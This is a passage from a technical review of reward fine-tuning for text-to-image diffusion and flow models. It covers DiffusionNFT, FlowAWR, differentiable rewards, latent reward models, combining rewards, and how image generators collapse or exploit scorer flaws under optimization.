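DiffusionNFT does not use step probabilities, so its images can come from an ordinary sampler that adds no noise during sampling. It then adds noise to the finished images, as in pretraining, and trains the network to predict velocities that lead toward high-scoring images and away from low-scoring ones. Strictly speaking, this is not a policy-gradient method, but like those methods it uses only reward values.

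Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlowAWR*, make the strength of the correction depend on the score. Let $u$ be the velocity that leads to one particular generated image and $v_{\text{old}}$ the velocity predicted by the generator that made it. The network learns the target

$$v_{\text{old}} + A_i\,(u - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad A_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\gamma}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{r_j/\gamma}} - 1,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly rewards count. For a group of two images whose rewards differ by 1, with $\gamma = 1$, the values of $A$ are about $+0.46$ and $-0.46$. The target moves 46 percent of the way toward the better image's velocity and the same distance away from the worse one's. The formula comes from a tilted distribution, but the distribution being tilted is that of a recent version of the generator. Repeated rounds therefore compound the tilt, and the result need not match a single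 tilt of the base model.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 21.75 on PickScore with classifier-free guidance before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with PickScore as the reward raised the score to 23.33 with Flow-GRPO after 4,000 iterations, 23.82 with DiffusionNFT after 2,000, and 24.12 with FlowAWR after 1,200. (The abstract gives Flow-GRPO 23.50, which is its score on a different set of prompts.) DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR also generate images without guidance, which halves the network calls per image, while Flow-GRPO still relies on it. Training on PickScore alone lowered Flow-GRPO's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54.

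These results only compare methods that learn from reward values, so they don't update the 2023 comparison with reward gradients. Wang and colleagues' runs on the same base model come closest to doing that. ReFL raised the model's HPSv2.1 score from 0.288 to 0.387 (not multiplied by ten), while FlowAWR reached 0.341. But FlowAWR trained on several rewards at once, and the two groups used different test prompts, so the gap is weak evidence about which family is stronger. SRPO, a direct-gradient method described in a later section, has been compared directly with DanceGRPO.

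### Reward gradients inside a policy-gradient method

Some recent methods keep the policy gradient and use reward gradients to supplement it. Yang and colleagues use reward gradients to assign credit for an image's score to its regions. Their generator represents an image as a grid of tokens, each covering a small patch. Their method, SGA-Flow-GRPO, computes a separate probability ratio for each token and multiplies the image's advantage by a weight for that token's region.

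The weights come from the size of the reward gradient at each location. Yang and colleagues found that large gradients often fell on regions that had little to do with the prompt, so a large gradient earns a *small* weight. They subtract the median gradient size, divide by the typical distance from the median, and pass the result through a sigmoid:

$$S = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{G - \mathrm{median}(G)}{\tau\,\mathrm{MAD}(G)}\right).$$

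Here $G$ is the gradient size at a location and MAD is the median absolute deviation. GenEval has no gradient, so PickScore and ImageReward supply the gradients. In the main experiment these two models affect only the weights, and GenEval alone provides the reward.

Yang and colleagues wanted smooth weights because the hard outlines from a segmentation program made training brittle. Their best setting was $\tau = 0.1$, the largest they tried. It gives a location one MAD above the median a weight of about 0.00005, and a location one MAD below a weight of about 0.99995. By definition, half of all locations lie at least one MAD from the median, so the map is close to a hard mask at the pixel level. A larger $\tau$ might work better.

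In the ablation, most of the speedup came from the token-wise ratios. Adding the gradient-based weights hardly changed how fast training converged, although it improved the final GenEval score. Clipping is one likely reason the ratios help. Before the first update on a batch, splitting the log-probability into tokens changes only the scale of the gradient, because the token log-probabilities add up to the total. After the model has been updated, clipping one ratio for the whole image can zero the gradient for an entire sampling step, while clipping by token zeroes it only for tokens whose ratios have changed too much.

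Euphonium, which Liu and colleagues describe, gives the gradient a more active part. During training it adds the gradient of a reward model for partly denoised images to the velocity at every sampling step:

$$\text{velocity used} = v_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,\nabla_{x_t} R_t(x_t),$$

with time running from noise to image, so that a positive $\alpha$ pushes the sample toward higher reward. The policy gradient then learns from images that already lean in a useful direction, and it needs less luck to find good ones. The reported gain on text-to-video training was 1.66 times faster convergence. That is far below the factors of 25 and 200 from 2023, but the baseline was a modern GRPO method and not DDPO. Euphonium also needs a reward model that can judge noisy latents, which is the difficulty that led Xu and colleagues to score one-step estimates in ReFL.

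## Building rewards that can be differentiated

A direct-gradient method needs every operation between the image and the score to pass a useful gradient back. Some scorers already do this, but others must be rewritten or approximated by a trained network.

### Rewriting a JPEG codec

JPEG file size has no useful derivative, so Clark and colleagues changed both the code and the reward. They re-implemented JPEG compression $c$ and decompression $d$ in JAX, a library that differentiates programs automatically, and fixed the compression ratio at 4. Their reward is the negative of the error that compression introduces:

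$$r(x) = -\lVert x - d(c(x)) \rVert^2.$$

A simple image survives compression almost unchanged and scores close to zero, while a detailed one loses more and scores lower.

The gradient depends on how the code treats rounding. JPEG converts blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. Suppose a coefficient is 14 and the step size is 10. JPEG stores 1, the decoder returns 10, and the error of 4 lowers the reward by 16. If $q(x)$ is the value that the decoder returns for a coefficient $x$, the derivative of the reward is

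$$-2\,(x - q(x))\,(1 - q'(x)).$$

The true slope $q'$ is zero almost everywhere, so the derivative is $-8$ and training pushes the coefficient from 14 toward 10. A coefficient of 3 rounds to 0, so training pushes it toward 0. Most coefficients for fine detail are small enough to be pushed toward 0 too, which makes the image smoother.

Programmers often train through rounding by treating its slope as 1. Here that would make the last factor zero, so rounding would contribute no gradient. A program can therefore run without errors and return a derivative that gives the generator nothing to learn from.

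Training on this reward had much the same effect as DDPO's training on file size, although the two rewards measure different things. Images became plain and smooth, or busy when the reward's sign was reversed. With too much training, the busy images lost their meaning, including one of an octopus with more than eight arms.

### Training a network to imitate a score

Some rewards, such as the score from a closed commercial service or a laboratory test, can't be rewritten as differentiable code. One can instead use them to score a set of images, train a network to predict the scores, and backpropagate through that network. LaSRO, which a later section covers, uses such a surrogate to train two-step generators.

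Uehara and colleagues warn that a surrogate trained on a fixed dataset can predict high rewards for images whose real reward is low. The data cover only a small part of all possible images, and fine-tuning moves the generator away from that part.

The natural remedy is to score new images from the current generator and retrain the surrogate on them, which takes more queries to the real scorer. Scoring 500 new images every 100 updates would take 10,000 queries over a run of 2,000 updates. DDPO needed 50,000 for its aesthetic run, so a surrogate might still save queries, but only if its gradient stays accurate between retraining rounds.

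### Adding and removing objects with a detector

OWL-ViT is an object detector that takes text queries and returns a bounding box and a confidence score for each match. Clark and colleagues used the sum of these scores as a reward and also tried the box areas. Both worked well because the scores and the box coordinates are differentiable outputs of a neural network.

To remove people from pictures of "a farmer market", they penalized detections for the queries "a person" and "people". Most images had people in the background before training but showed only vegetables afterwards. For the prompt "a bowl of fruit", they rewarded detections of strawberries, and the bowls filled with more and more strawberries during training. A sum of detection scores grows with every extra object, so it rewards quantity as well as presence, while using only the highest score would reward presence alone.

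Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a generator to leave out books even when the prompt asked for "fruits and books". A reward for removing an object does not depend on the prompt, so nothing in it would stop the generator from also dropping people when someone asks for a portrait.

### Preference models as a source of gradients

ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are neural networks, so they need no rewriting to be differentiable. How well their gradients work depends on their training and on how images are preprocessed.

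Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. BLIP extracts features from the picture and the prompt, combines them through cross-attention, and passes the result to a small network that outputs one number. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. For a pair in which people preferred $x_i$ to $x_j$, the training loss is

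$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f(c, x_i) - f(c, x_j)\big).$$

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image. ImageReward agreed with the human choice in 65.1 percent of test comparisons, about as often as annotators agreed with one another (65.3 percent). Part of what ImageReward learned must be noise, and the reward gradient pushes the generator toward that noise too.

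HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of OpenCLIP-H, a large CLIP model. HPSv2's data came from annotators who compared images from many generators, while PickScore's came from a web app whose users rated pairs of images they had generated. Both models turn the image and the prompt into vectors, $u$ and $v$, and give a score proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. Before scaling, the gradient of the score with respect to $u$ has length $\sin(\text{angle})/\lVert u \rVert$. For a cosine of 0.27, about what HPSv2 gives untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, the sine is 0.96. At 0.35, after DRaFT, it is still 0.94. The sine hardly falls as the score rises, so the reward itself does not slow training.

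**Resizing.** CLIP-based scorers usually take small images, often 224 by 224 pixels, which is about 19 percent of the pixels in a 512-by-512 image and 5 percent of those in a 1,024-by-1,024 one. The scorer's gradient can't correct detail that resizing removes. Plain bilinear shrinking also computes each output pixel from only four input pixels, so when it reduces a 1,024-pixel image to 224, about four fifths of the input pixels receive no gradient. Filtering the image before shrinking it spreads the gradient over every pixel.

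Scoring code usually clamps pixel values to the allowed range. The derivative of clamping is zero outside that range, so a pixel that has gone past pure white gets no gradient to bring it back. Ordinary image-loading code rounds pixels to 8-bit integers, which blocks the gradient entirely, so the training code has to resize and normalize the decoder's output directly.

Gradient sizes differ between rewards mainly because the scorers have different output ranges. The aesthetic score runs from 1 to 10, while HPSv2 scores vary by only a few hundredths. CLIP's normalization has a smaller effect: it divides each colour channel by about 0.27, which multiplies the gradient by about 3.7. Adam mostly cancels the overall gradient size when there is a single reward, but with several rewards, their relative gradient sizes determine which one dominates.

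### Vision-language judges

Newer scorers use vision-language models, which usually judge pictures better than CLIP but take far more computation. Whether one can backpropagate through them depends on how they produce a score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides them into several designs. Some replace the model's text output with a small network that outputs a number, which is simple to differentiate. HPSv3, the successor of HPSv2, does this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Others write out their reasoning before giving a score. They generate this text one word at a time, and it is impractical to pass a gradient back through these discrete choices.

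RewardDance, ByteDance's reward model from the section on ReFL, avoids the problem because its reward is the probability of a "yes", which the model computes before it outputs any word. This probability is a smooth function of the image, and one forward and backward pass gives its gradient.

The probability flattens near its limits, however. Write it as $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, where $z$ is the log-odds of "yes". Then

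$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so for the same slope in $z$, an image at $p=0.99$ contributes a gradient about 25 times smaller than one at $p=0.5$. This limits further changes to images that already score well, but the factor is just as small at $p=0.01$, so the worst images also get little correction. Using $z$ as the reward would remove both effects.

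### Scoring latents directly

With a pixel-based scorer, the backward pass goes through both the scorer and the image decoder. A scorer that takes latents as input skips the decoder and can also score partly denoised images, which pixel-based scorers handle badly.

Liu and colleagues built such a scorer, DiNa-LRM, from an image generator. A generator's network already knows how to read noisy latents and prompts, so they took Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it to score images instead of making them. The scorer works in four steps:

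1. It adds noise to the latent and runs the generator's network on the result.
2. It collects the image and text features from 12 of the network's layers and adjusts them for the noise level.
3. A small transformer with learned query tokens gathers the relevant features.
4. A final small network turns them into one score.

The training data were about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3. For each pair, the program draws a random noise level between 0 and 1 and adds the same noise to both images. Heavy noise hides the differences between them, so the training formula expects less certainty. It sets the probability that people prefer the first image to

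$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma_t^2 + 0.01)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. A score gap of 0.2 means 92 percent certainty on clean images but only 55 percent at a noise level of 0.8. Compared with a fixed uncertainty, this raised average accuracy from 70.7 to 71.5 percent.

DiNa-LRM judges finished images best after adding noise again. Its accuracy peaked at noise levels between 0.3 and 0.7 and fell on nearly clean latents, so the default level is 0.4. Liu and colleagues compared reward models on four sets of human choices:

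| Reward model | Built on | Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | Picture | 65.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP | Picture | 69.5% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | Picture | 70.1% |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model, 7 billion parameters | Picture | 74.8% |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Noisy latent | 71.5% |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Noisy latents | 72.5% |

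They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ReFL, once with HPSv3 as the reward and once with DiNa-LRM. Each run took 150 updates with 256 images per batch. For a single update on one 1,024-by-1,024 image, DiNa-LRM used 51.4 percent less peak memory than HPSv3 and 71.1 percent less computation for scoring.

When the generator was trained with DiNa-LRM, the DiNa-LRM score rose faster than the HPSv3 score did in the HPSv3 run. PickScore, the held-out reward, also rose faster with DiNa-LRM. This is surprising because HPSv3 ranks images more accurately. The difference could come from the gradient or from the hyperparameters, which were the same in both runs and may have suited one reward better. The comparison also covers only 150 updates, the beginning of training. In longer runs, DiNa-LRM led to reward hacking, such as unrequested objects and a drift in style.

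A latent scorer also works only with generators that share its latent space, and it may miss flaws that appear only in the decoded pixels. A direct-gradient method could then make those flaws worse without lowering the score.

**DeFlowCritic.** Preference datasets mostly record which picture people like better, and contain little information about whether a picture shows the right number of objects in the right places. Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, trained a latent critic, DeFlowCritic, to judge this. They made about 5,000 reference images with GPT-Image-1.5, a commercial generator, and removed the faulty ones by hand. Each image has one correct prompt and four to seven altered ones. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, a prompt with one wrong colour gets a target score of 0.75, one with both colours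 wrong gets 0.5, and one with both objects wrong gets 0.

The critic also starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It adds LoRA weights and 16 query tokens that attend to the image and the prompt, and it averages the query tokens to produce a score between 0 and 1. Three training losses push each score toward its target, put the prompts for one image in the right order, and keep the network able to denoise the reference images. Training took about 8 hours on one H100 GPU.

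Khan and colleagues tested how often the critic scored the correct prompt above every altered one. It did so 97.1 percent of the time at noise level 465 and 91.0 percent at 780, on a scale where 0 is clean and 1,000 is pure noise. A vision-language model fine-tuned on the same data and given decoded noisy pictures fell from 92.2 to 67.2 percent between the same two levels. This suggests that the generator's own features suit noisy inputs better.

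They used the critic to reward individual sampling steps in Flow-GRPO and to pick promising candidates during sampling, but did not backpropagate through it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 18.1 on GenEval2, which tests whether images match complex prompts. It reached 21.4 after training with the critic and 23.4 with standard Flow-GRPO, which trained on the original GenEval score. Training with the critic gave better-looking images, with an HPSv3 score of 8.07 against 7.13.

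The critic run took a tenth as long as standard Flow-GRPO. The speedup came from dropping classifier-free guidance and the KL penalty, since a run that dropped both but had no critic took just as little time. The critic protected image quality, since the run without it scored only 4.45 on HPSv3.

The critic also learned to favour one generator's images over another's, a preference that nobody had labelled. Khan and colleagues collected images that all matched their prompts, and the critic gave those from GPT-Image-1.5 an average score of 0.97 and those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 0.82. A generator trained with the critic's gradient would probably move toward the style of the reference images as well as toward correct content.

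### Why a good ranker can have a poor gradient

Preference accuracy measures whether a scorer ranks existing images correctly. Training uses the score's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest from a given image, and this can be a bad direction to change the image even when the scorer ranks images correctly.

Suppose an image has two features, a cat's shape $s$ and a cat's texture $u$. In the training photographs, cats have both ($s=u=1$) and other animals have neither ($s=u=0$). A scorer $f = w_s s + w_u u$ ranks every cat above every other animal whenever $w_s + w_u$ is positive. Weights $(w_s, w_u)$ of $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ therefore both give a perfect ranking, but following the gradient changes only the texture in the first case and makes the animal less cat-shaped in the second. Shape and texture always occur together in the training data, so the data can't determine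 the gradient for each one separately.

Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator for images that ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, would classify as cats. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The trained generator drew all three animals with their own shapes but cat-like fur. Clark and colleagues attribute this to a known bias of such classifiers toward texture. The classifier works well on photographs because shape and texture go together there, but the generator could earn the reward by changing only the texture.

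The generator partly limits this problem. The reward gradient has to pass back through the decoder and the network's weights, which can produce some changes more easily than others. For example, isolated pixel noise that fools a classifier may be hard to produce for every prompt and starting noise, while a furry texture is easy.

Scoring noisy copies of an image may also improve the gradient, because averaging the score over many copies smooths out narrow ripples in the scorer. In the earlier example, a ripple of $0.01\sin(20{,}000\,a\cdot x)$ made the pathwise gradient useless. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would shrink that ripple in the average score by a factor of $e^{200}$. The gradient at each noisy copy still includes the ripple's full slope, so the benefit appears only after averaging over many copies or updates. This smoothing may help explain why DRaFT-LV, which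 scores several re-noised images, learns faster, and why DiNa-LRM trained faster than a more accurate scorer. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Researchers have mostly judged reward gradients by training a generator on one reward and measuring another. This tests the reward, the training method and its settings together. The cat example may explain why accuracy on unfamiliar preference data was the better predictor of RewardDance's training gains, since features that usually occur together are more likely to appear separately in such data.

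A more direct check would compare the predicted gain in score with the actual gain. For a small step of length $\delta$ along the gradient $g$, the score should rise by about $\delta\lVert g\rVert$. A much smaller rise would mean that the slope holds only very close to the starting image. This check would find rough scorers but not misleading ones such as the cat-texture scorer, which would pass it. To find those, people would have to compare the image before and after the step.

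### Combining rewards

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. For their large mixed run, Clark and colleagues gave PickScore a weight of 10, HPSv2 a weight of 2 and the aesthetic score a weight of 0.05. They say the weights vary so widely because the rewards' gradients differ greatly in size. They chose the weights by looking at samples from a few settings.

The weights differ so much because the two scores rose by very different amounts in earlier results. DRaFT-LV raised HPSv2 by about 0.084, and AlignProp raised the aesthetic score by about 3.2 on its training prompts. With the weights above, these gains would add 0.17 and 0.16 to the total. Without weights, the aesthetic gain would count 38 times as much as the HPSv2 gain.

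Weights also matter when rewards conflict. Suppose that the gradients of two rewards have lengths 1 and 10 and point 120 degrees apart. A small step along their plain sum lowers the first reward, since $1 + 10\cos 120^\circ = -4$. Weighting the second reward by 0.1 makes the lengths equal. The same calculation then gives $1 + \cos 120^\circ = 0.5$ for each weighted reward, so both rewards rise. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no weights can make both rewards rise.

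In an example with policy gradients, Khan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the fast version of Flow-GRPO. Using GenEval as the only reward raised the model's GenEval2 score from 18.1 to 22.7. Adding the aesthetic score as a second reward raised that score from 5.17 to 6.91 but lowered GenEval2 to 12.5, below the base model's score.

Finding good weights takes a new training run for each attempt. Mixing LoRA weights avoids this. Clark and colleagues trained one set of LoRA weights on PickScore and another on HPSv2, and then generated images with

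$$\alpha\,\theta_{\text{PickScore}} + \beta\,\theta_{\text{HPSv2}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 1. The images moved smoothly between the two styles and were more saturated and more detailed than the base model's. Multiplying a single set by a number below 1 weakens its effect in the same way, so a user can choose the strength after training. Prabhudesai and colleagues also report that averaging the weights of two fine-tuned generators maximizes a combination of their rewards.

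Mixing works as long as the image changes roughly in proportion to the weights, so that the effects of two small changes add. This may not hold after long training, when each change is large. With LoRA, mixing the products $BA$ avoids two problems that come from mixing $A$ and $B$ separately. LoRA adds $BAx$ to a layer's output, so halving both matrices leaves a quarter of the effect, and adding two runs' matrices before multiplying them creates cross terms that neither run produced.

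One could also run both trained generators at every sampling step and add their predictions. Clark and colleagues decided against this because generation time would grow with the number of rewards, whereas a generator with mixed weights takes no longer to run than either one alone.

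## Collapse and reward hacking on the aesthetic score

Training too long on even a single reward can spoil a generator. The clearest case is DRaFT's run on the LAION aesthetic score, in which Clark and colleagues saw the images improve and then converge on one picture. They call this reward hacking, meaning that training raises the reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model rather than by improving the images.

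### From better animals to one picture

The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The aesthetic predictor is a small network, trained on human ratings, on top of a CLIP image encoder. Each run made 8,000 images over 2,000 updates, or about 178 for each animal.

The useful part of the run was probably short. If the 200-fold speedup over DDPO is measured in images, DRaFT reached DDPO's score about 3 percent of the way through its run. Clark and colleagues show the collapse in samples from successive points in training but give no diversity score, so it is unclear when variety began to fall.

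One of their baselines indicates what the predictor rewards. They tried many prompt wordings on the base model and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. That prompt asked for "a stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting and golden hour light. It specifies the medium and lighting but nothing about the animal itself. A generator could draw 45 different animals in that style, so a shared style can't fully explain the collapse.

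The weight decay of 0.1 restrained the run only slightly. In the usual form of the optimizer, each update shrinks the LoRA weights by the learning rate times the decay, which here is 0.004 percent. Over 2,000 updates this adds up to about 8 percent, too little to stop a collapse.

### Why the optimum is a single image

The average reward of a distribution of images $q$ is a weighted sum, $\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)$, which is largest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring image. Suppose three images score 7.1, 7.0 and 6.0. Drawing them equally often gives an average of 6.7, while always drawing the first gives 7.1. The 0.1 gap between the first two is surely smaller than the scorer's error, but maximizing the average still means never drawing the second.

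The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so the image that scores highest for "cat" also scores highest for "dog". With a scorer that does use the prompt, the best image can differ from prompt to prompt.

A KL penalty changes this. If the base model draws the three images equally often, their shares under the tilted distribution are 45, 40 and 15 percent at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first two images have 73 and 27 percent, and the third has almost none.

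Nothing in the reward gradient keeps the images different from one another, either. The gradient for each image depends only on that image, so it is the same whether or not other images are identical to it. All the images come from the same weights, so a change that raises most scores spreads to the images for every prompt.

This part of the explanation applies to policy gradients too, since they maximize the same average. In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a small network that generates points from several clusters, some of them rewarded. GRPO training collapsed onto one rewarded cluster, even with a KL penalty. In theory, the exact optimum of the penalized objective keeps every cluster that the base model covers, so the collapse must have come from a weak penalty or from the optimization.

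The other part of the explanation is error in the scorer. Suppose a scorer learned from pictures with colour saturation $s$ between 0.2 and 0.7, and raters liked the more saturated ones, so it fits the score $5 + 2s$. If real preference peaks at 0.8, the training data doesn't show this. The scorer's slope is still 2 at full saturation, so the reward gradient keeps pushing every image toward stronger colour, even where the scorer is only extrapolating.

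### Other ways in which images go wrong

Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 alone and on PickScore alone, published unselected samples, and described them as overfitted, less diverse and less photorealistic. Their generator trained on a mix of rewards added unwanted detail to simple drawings, and preference data may explain that too. If people who compare pictures side by side tend to choose the more detailed one, a generator can learn to add detail whatever the request.

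The octopus with extra arms came from too much training on the reward for images that compress badly. Training on CLIP similarity, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, caused a milder failure. The score went up as intended, but image quality got worse after many training steps.

Long runs with DiNa-LRM produced images containing objects that the prompts hadn't asked for. Liu and colleagues also warn that training can amplify biases in preference data and lead to stereotyped pictures. Developers can also narrow content deliberately. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to avoid images that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and for the prompt "swimsuit" it switched from showing people wearing swimsuits to showing swimsuits laid flat.

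Even without a learned scorer, a reward can distort images if its formula is computed correctly but gives high scores to images people don't want. Clark and colleagues rewarded images for differing from their own rotated copies, measured by squared pixel difference. That difference is largest when pixels are at the ends of their range, and the trained generator produced stylized black-and-white images.

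### Measuring the damage

The training reward can't reveal its own exploitation, so researchers use other measures, and each one misses something.

The simplest check for reward hacking is to score the images with a second, held-out reward model. In the short DiNa-LRM run, PickScore rose along with the training reward, which suggests that the early gains were real. The check is weaker when the two reward models are related. HPSv2 and PickScore share a CLIP model, so they may overrate the same things.

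Held-out rewards can also give conflicting evidence about image quality. When Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval with MixGRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 rose from 0.301 to 0.310 but PickScore fell from 22.30 to 21.85.

Preference scores also can't detect collapse, because each image is scored separately. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore report them but don't count them as evidence about reward hacking.

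**Diversity scores.** These compare images made from the same prompt with different starting noises. DreamSim is a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. It turns an image into a vector $z$ of length 1, and the diversity of a generator is the average distance between pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,1 - z \cdot z'\,] = 1 - \lVert \mathbb{E}[z] \rVert^2.$$

If every image is the same, the average vector has length 1 and the diversity is 0. But an average over pairs can hide a partial collapse. A generator that alternates between two pictures with perpendicular vectors would score 0.5, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which produces more varied images, scores 0.302 on the GenEval test prompts before training.

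Li and colleagues use the average *logarithm* of the distance between latents, which drops sharply when any two images nearly coincide. They interpret negative values as evidence of mode collapse. But FLUX.1-dev scores between $-0.06$ and $-0.03$ before any reward training, so comparing a score with the base model's is more informative than checking whether it is negative.

Both scores also count bad images as diverse. A generator that fails in a different way each time would do well on them.

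**Distance from the base model.** The Fréchet distance, known as FID when it uses the features of an image classifier called Inception, compares the mean and covariance of image features from two sources. With a single feature it reduces to

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. If the base model has $s = 1$, a generator that collapses to one image at the base model's mean gets a distance of 1. A generator that keeps all its variety but shifts its style by one standard deviation also gets 1. The number therefore needs a diversity score beside it.

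Measuring distance from the base model also penalizes improvements. A generator that learns to put objects where the prompt asks must move away from a base model that puts them elsewhere. The measured distance depends on the number of images too. Passaro and colleagues compare 64 images per prompt from each generator and get values above 100, which are not comparable with FIDs computed on tens of thousands of images.

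Human raters notice flaws that no scorer has learned to detect, but they see few images at a time. In AlignProp's comparison, for example, raters saw two images per method and judged only quality and match to the text. A generator that produces the same attractive image from every noise sample could win on both. To detect collapse, raters would need to see a grid of images for each prompt and judge how varied they are.

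### Do reward gradients hack sooner?

Methods that backpropagate the reward almost certainly collapse after less training time than DDPO, since they raise the reward much faster. It is more useful to compare how much variety or quality each method has lost by the time it reaches a given reward. The published comparisons of DRaFT and AlignProp with DDPO do not do this. DRaFT collapsed at some point in a run that continued far past DDPO's score, so its collapse is not evidence that DDPO would have kept more variety at the same score.

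Passaro and colleagues compare methods at matched reward. They train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and evaluate each run at the first checkpoint that reaches a set score. All their methods learn from reward values without differentiating the reward. AWM and RAM train the generator on its own images with the ordinary flow-matching loss, weighting each image by how well it scored.

| Method, at GenEval 0.95 | Training speed relative to Flow-GRPO | FID against base model | DreamSim diversity |
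|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (GenEval 0.63) | – | – | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 114 | 0.155 |
| AWM | 8 | 159 | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT | 24 | 144 | 0.109 |
| RAM, KL strength 3 | 44 | 113 | 0.184 |
| RAM, KL strength 2 | 57 | 117 | 0.170 |

Every method lost at least a third of the base model's diversity. Training speed did not predict how much diversity a method lost, since RAM trained fastest and kept the most. Only the RAM rows average several random seeds, and the methods limit drift in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the table is evidence that fast training does not cause collapse by itself.

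The measured loss of diversity also depends on the test prompts. Flow-GRPO lost 49 percent of the base model's diversity on prompts like those it trained on, but 31 percent on DrawBench, a general set of prompts.

Even at the same score, reward gradients might damage images differently than policy gradients do. A policy gradient can only reinforce changes that appear among its samples. In a latent with 16,384 values, a random change typically has only about $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}$, or 1/128, of its length in any one direction, so it is unlikely to produce a precise, faint pattern that fools the scorer. The reward gradient gives the direction of that pattern directly. The high-frequency noise that ReFL learned to add is consistent with this explanation. So is DDPO's drift toward cartoons under a language-model reward, a broad change of style that random sampling can easily find.

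This is only a plausible account. One could test it by training the same base model with DRaFT and DDPO to the same aesthetic score, then comparing the diversity of their images and having people look for artefacts.

Clark and colleagues see some value in a method that finds a reward's flaws quickly, because developers can't fix flaws they don't know about. ByteDance uses the same approach when it repeatedly retrains reward models on bad cases, as described in the section on ReFL.

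### Remedies tested with DRaFT

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and measured how well the result scored on PickScore. They compared three ways of limiting the training:

- LoRA scaling shrinks the trained LoRA weights at generation time.
- Early stopping uses a checkpoint from earlier in the run.
- A KL penalty adds $\beta\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$ to the loss, which keeps the network's noise prediction close to the base model's.

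Each remedy gives a range of generators, from barely changed to fully trained, that trade one score against the other. LoRA scaling gave the best trade-off, although the results appear only as plotted curves. It also takes the least compute to tune, because one training run is enough to try every strength, while the KL penalty needs a new run for each value of $\beta$. Clark and colleagues scaled the LoRA weights by 0.75 for the samples from their mixed-reward generator.

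The paper doesn't explain why scaling beat early stopping. The two methods produce different generators. An early checkpoint lies on the path the weights took during training, which may curve, while a scaled model lies on the straight line between the base and final weights.

The test may underestimate the KL penalty, because Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step. Passaro and colleagues explain that, for a sampler that adds noise, a weighted sum of such squared differences over *all* steps equals the KL divergence between the full sampling processes, which is an upper limit on the divergence between the final images. A penalty on the last step does not limit drift in the earlier steps, which set the layout.

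Clark and colleagues also tried to stop the collapse on the aesthetic score directly, by applying dropout to the aesthetic predictor. Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each pass, which should make the network's quirks harder to exploit. The generator collapsed even when dropout switched off 95 percent of the units. This is less surprising given that the objective doesn't reward variety, and that even a noisy scorer has some image that scores highest on average over many passes.

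Their other attempt rewarded differences between images in the same batch. Comparing all pairs takes too much computation, so they compared each batch with a reversed copy of itself. They measured the difference by plain pixel distance or with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. Neither gave satisfactory results. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a batch more varied, but lowered the aesthetic score and made them overly stylized.

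The pairing may be part of the problem. A batch of four has only two pairs, and with prompts drawn at random from a set of 45, the two images in a pair share a prompt about 2 percent of the time. The term therefore mostly pushed apart images of different animals, such as cats and dogs, although variety was also missing among images of the same animal.

### Rewarding variety within a prompt

Passaro and colleagues correct both weaknesses in a method called DFR (Distributional Functional Rewards). For each prompt it generates a group of images and adds a term to each image's reward that depends on the rest of the group. One version measures distances between latents:

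$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^b - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{base}}}\,\lVert x - y \rVert^b,$$

where $q$ is the current generator's distribution and $b$ lies between 0 and 2. The left-hand term rewards an image for being far from the generator's other images, and the right-hand term penalizes it for being far from the base model's.

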